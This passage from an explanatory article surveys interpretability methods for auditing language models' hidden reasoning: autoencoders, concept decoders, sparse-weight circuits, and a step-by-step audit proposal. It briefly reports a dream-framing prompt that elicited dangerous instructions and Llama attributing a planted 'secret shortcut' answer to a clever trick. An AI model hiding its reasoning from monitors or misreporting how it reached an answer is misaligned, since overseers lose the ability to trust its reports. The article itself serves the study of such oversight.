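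*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives evidence that better reconstruction does not guarantee better explanation. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and made the model answer math problems immediately, so that any working had to stay in its hidden states. Early in training, the descriptions increasingly mentioned a plausible solution method. Later they did so less often, although the reconstructions kept improving. A developer who judged the tool by FVE alone would have kept training past the point where it was most useful for auditing reasoning.

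A short final phase of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate by rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones, as judged by another model. Applying this throughout training made the descriptions vague. This method also can't directly correct claims about the model's reasoning, because nobody can check those against the text.

Neither this change nor the others improved results on detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, a test that matters a good deal to auditors. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that a hidden state may hold little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools that read hidden states, including these autoencoders, were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter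 the model's behaviour.

Compute requirements also limit the method. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and describing one state requires generating about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply the method to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Text that stands in for hidden states

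A latent model doesn't become readable by reasoning through such descriptions, at least under Sheffield and colleagues' rule for NLS depth. The rule doesn't count text as a readable step if the developer has strongly optimised it to encode a model's opaque states.

Pre-training on human writing teaches a model to use words as people do. Training a model to write text from which a reconstructor can rebuild a vector adds a different goal, for which the best wording is whatever the reconstructor can use. The text starts out with ordinary meanings, and a penalty may preserve them for a while, but the training rewards the model for using words to encode the vector. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also distort a chain of thought, but it doesn't directly reward using words as a code for hidden states.

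The exclusion applies only when the model computes with the text. An auditor who runs an autoencoder on saved states does not change the model's depth, because the model never depended on the descriptions.

### Concept decoders and learned bottlenecks

A natural language autoencoder does not show an auditor which part of a state led to a claim. Predictive concept decoders address this by limiting the information about the state behind each answer to a short list of concepts. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research organisation Transluce, describes an encoder trained to express each hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B with 16 concepts out of 32,768. A second language model, the decoder, receives only the active concepts and a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" The encoder does not receive the question, so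 it has to select concepts that are useful in general.

The list of 16 concepts is both a built-in step and a limit on information flow, and the concepts are recovered factors. The encoder and decoder learn the concepts together by predicting the next words of ordinary web text from the concepts active just before. An automatic procedure names the concepts afterwards.

In one test, the prompt got Llama to give dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder identified the harmful request in 50% of cases, while every other method, including asking Llama itself, did so in fewer than 30%. In another test, the prompt included the answer to a question about a large prime number and described that answer as a secret shortcut. Llama's own explanation was usually that it had used a clever trick, while the decoder's output often mentioned the shortcut.

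However, the decoder reported the shortcut best when Huang and colleagues removed the list of concepts and let it read the full state. Removing the list also more than tripled its success on one of the other tricks. An auditor who wants to trace an answer to 16 concepts must therefore accept answers that miss more. More training data helped the decoder pass information through the list, but the quality of the concepts levelled off after about 100 million tokens, and sparse autoencoders with 50 active concepts overtook the decoder on this measure.

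Tracing an answer to its concepts can also give an auditor too much confidence. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A legal concept was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases, which the researchers take as independent support for the decoder's account. However, the concept's automatically generated name begins with "tokens like '.'", so it may well be active on many harmless prompts too, and the researchers report no comparison with such prompts. The evidence is more convincing for Llama's frequent claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Concepts related to dates were active in more than 90% of such questions, and earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

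Another way to avoid labelling concepts by hand is to turn recovered factors into a concept bottleneck. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the image representations of CLIP, a model that links pictures and text. A language model that can read images names each direction from the pictures that activate it most strongly, and the named directions become the slots of the bottleneck. The slots therefore match distinctions that CLIP already makes, while a list of concepts written in advance may not.

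The drawback is that a person no longer decides what the slots mean. Each name is a guess from a few examples, the scores can carry more information than the name describes, and a second training run may not produce the same slots. The recovered slots may still help with accuracy, which can fall when a task depends strongly on concepts outside a labelled set (*Concept frustration*, 2026).

### Transformers with few connections

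All these methods examine hidden states and reveal little about the calculation between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each unit can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

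Nobody labels anything during training, so the researchers still had to recover the circuits. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of units that could perform the task with all other units held at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, which shows that the model used it.

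One circuit with nine connections determines whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer computes two values. The first detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention block uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

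A circuit for nested brackets measures the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers derived the failure from the circuit before they saw it.

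Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They haven't kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. People also took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, although *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports progress in automating this, with explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights. The tasks are also much simpler than a chain of reasoning, because the model only has to choose between two possible next tokens.

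To study ordinary models, the team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate each model's states into the other's. The results are preliminary. An explanation obtained this way is only as accurate as the translation, so the method requires the work of building a readable model and still leaves the uncertainty of interpreting an ordinary one.

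### Auditing one latent model step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know how DiffusionGemma solves the "Gold" task. The DeepMind team restricted the channel, measured performance and examined the tokens. The team lists interventions across denoising steps as an open problem, so the later part of this audit is a proposal. The auditor starts with 2 and 11 to avoid well-known sequences, which the model may have memorised. The next terms are 13, 24, 37 and 61, and the correct output is "1Gold, 24, 37, 61".

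She first restricts the channel by keeping only tokens with a probability of at least 0.03. Unlike the DeepMind team, she also rounds the probabilities to the nearest 0.05 and rescales them to sum to 1, so that small differences can't carry a message.

Then she checks performance on this task, since a good benchmark average could hide a failure here. If the model solves 120 of 200 such sequences normally and 118 with the restriction, it hardly needs the information she removed. If it solves only 70 with the restriction, it was using information she can't yet read, and she has to loosen the restriction or decode the full vectors. She should also ask which version the developer will release. If it is the restricted one, only the information the restriction allows can pass between steps in the released model. If it is the original, she has shown only that the model can manage without the removed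 information, and the released model may still use it.

Next she decodes what remains, mostly by reading the saved tokens. She looks for a 3 at the place where "Gold" later appears. As a control, she counts how often a 3 appears there in sequences such as 2, 12, 14, whose third term doesn't end in 3. If it is much rarer in those, the 3 is probably part of the calculation.

To test whether the model uses it, she changes the 3 to a 4 before the later terms have settled. The digit is in both the canvas and the vector for that position, so she has to change both. She also has to keep them changed in every later step, because the model could otherwise restore the 3 by adding 2 and 11 again. If the later terms depend on the stored value, they should become

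$$11 + 14 = 25, \qquad 14 + 25 = 39, \qquad 25 + 39 = 64$$

If she gets 25 followed by 38, the model used the stored 14 once and then a fresh 13. If she still gets 24, 37 and 61, the model didn't need the stored digit, perhaps because it worked out several terms within one step. She compares these results with the effect of changing an unrelated token in the same way.

If the terms change to 25, 39 and 64, the auditor knows that the model reads the hidden digit and computes with it, but not how it does the addition, which happens in the layers within a step. Those layers are about as deep as a whole pass through Gemma 4, and the DeepMind team had trouble getting vocabulary projection to work on them. A natural language autoencoder might do better, but the team lists trying one as future work too. The auditor also can't say much about prompts unlike these. A threshold that doesn't hurt performance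 on average could still remove something the model needs for a few unusual problems, and nobody has yet searched for such problems systematically.
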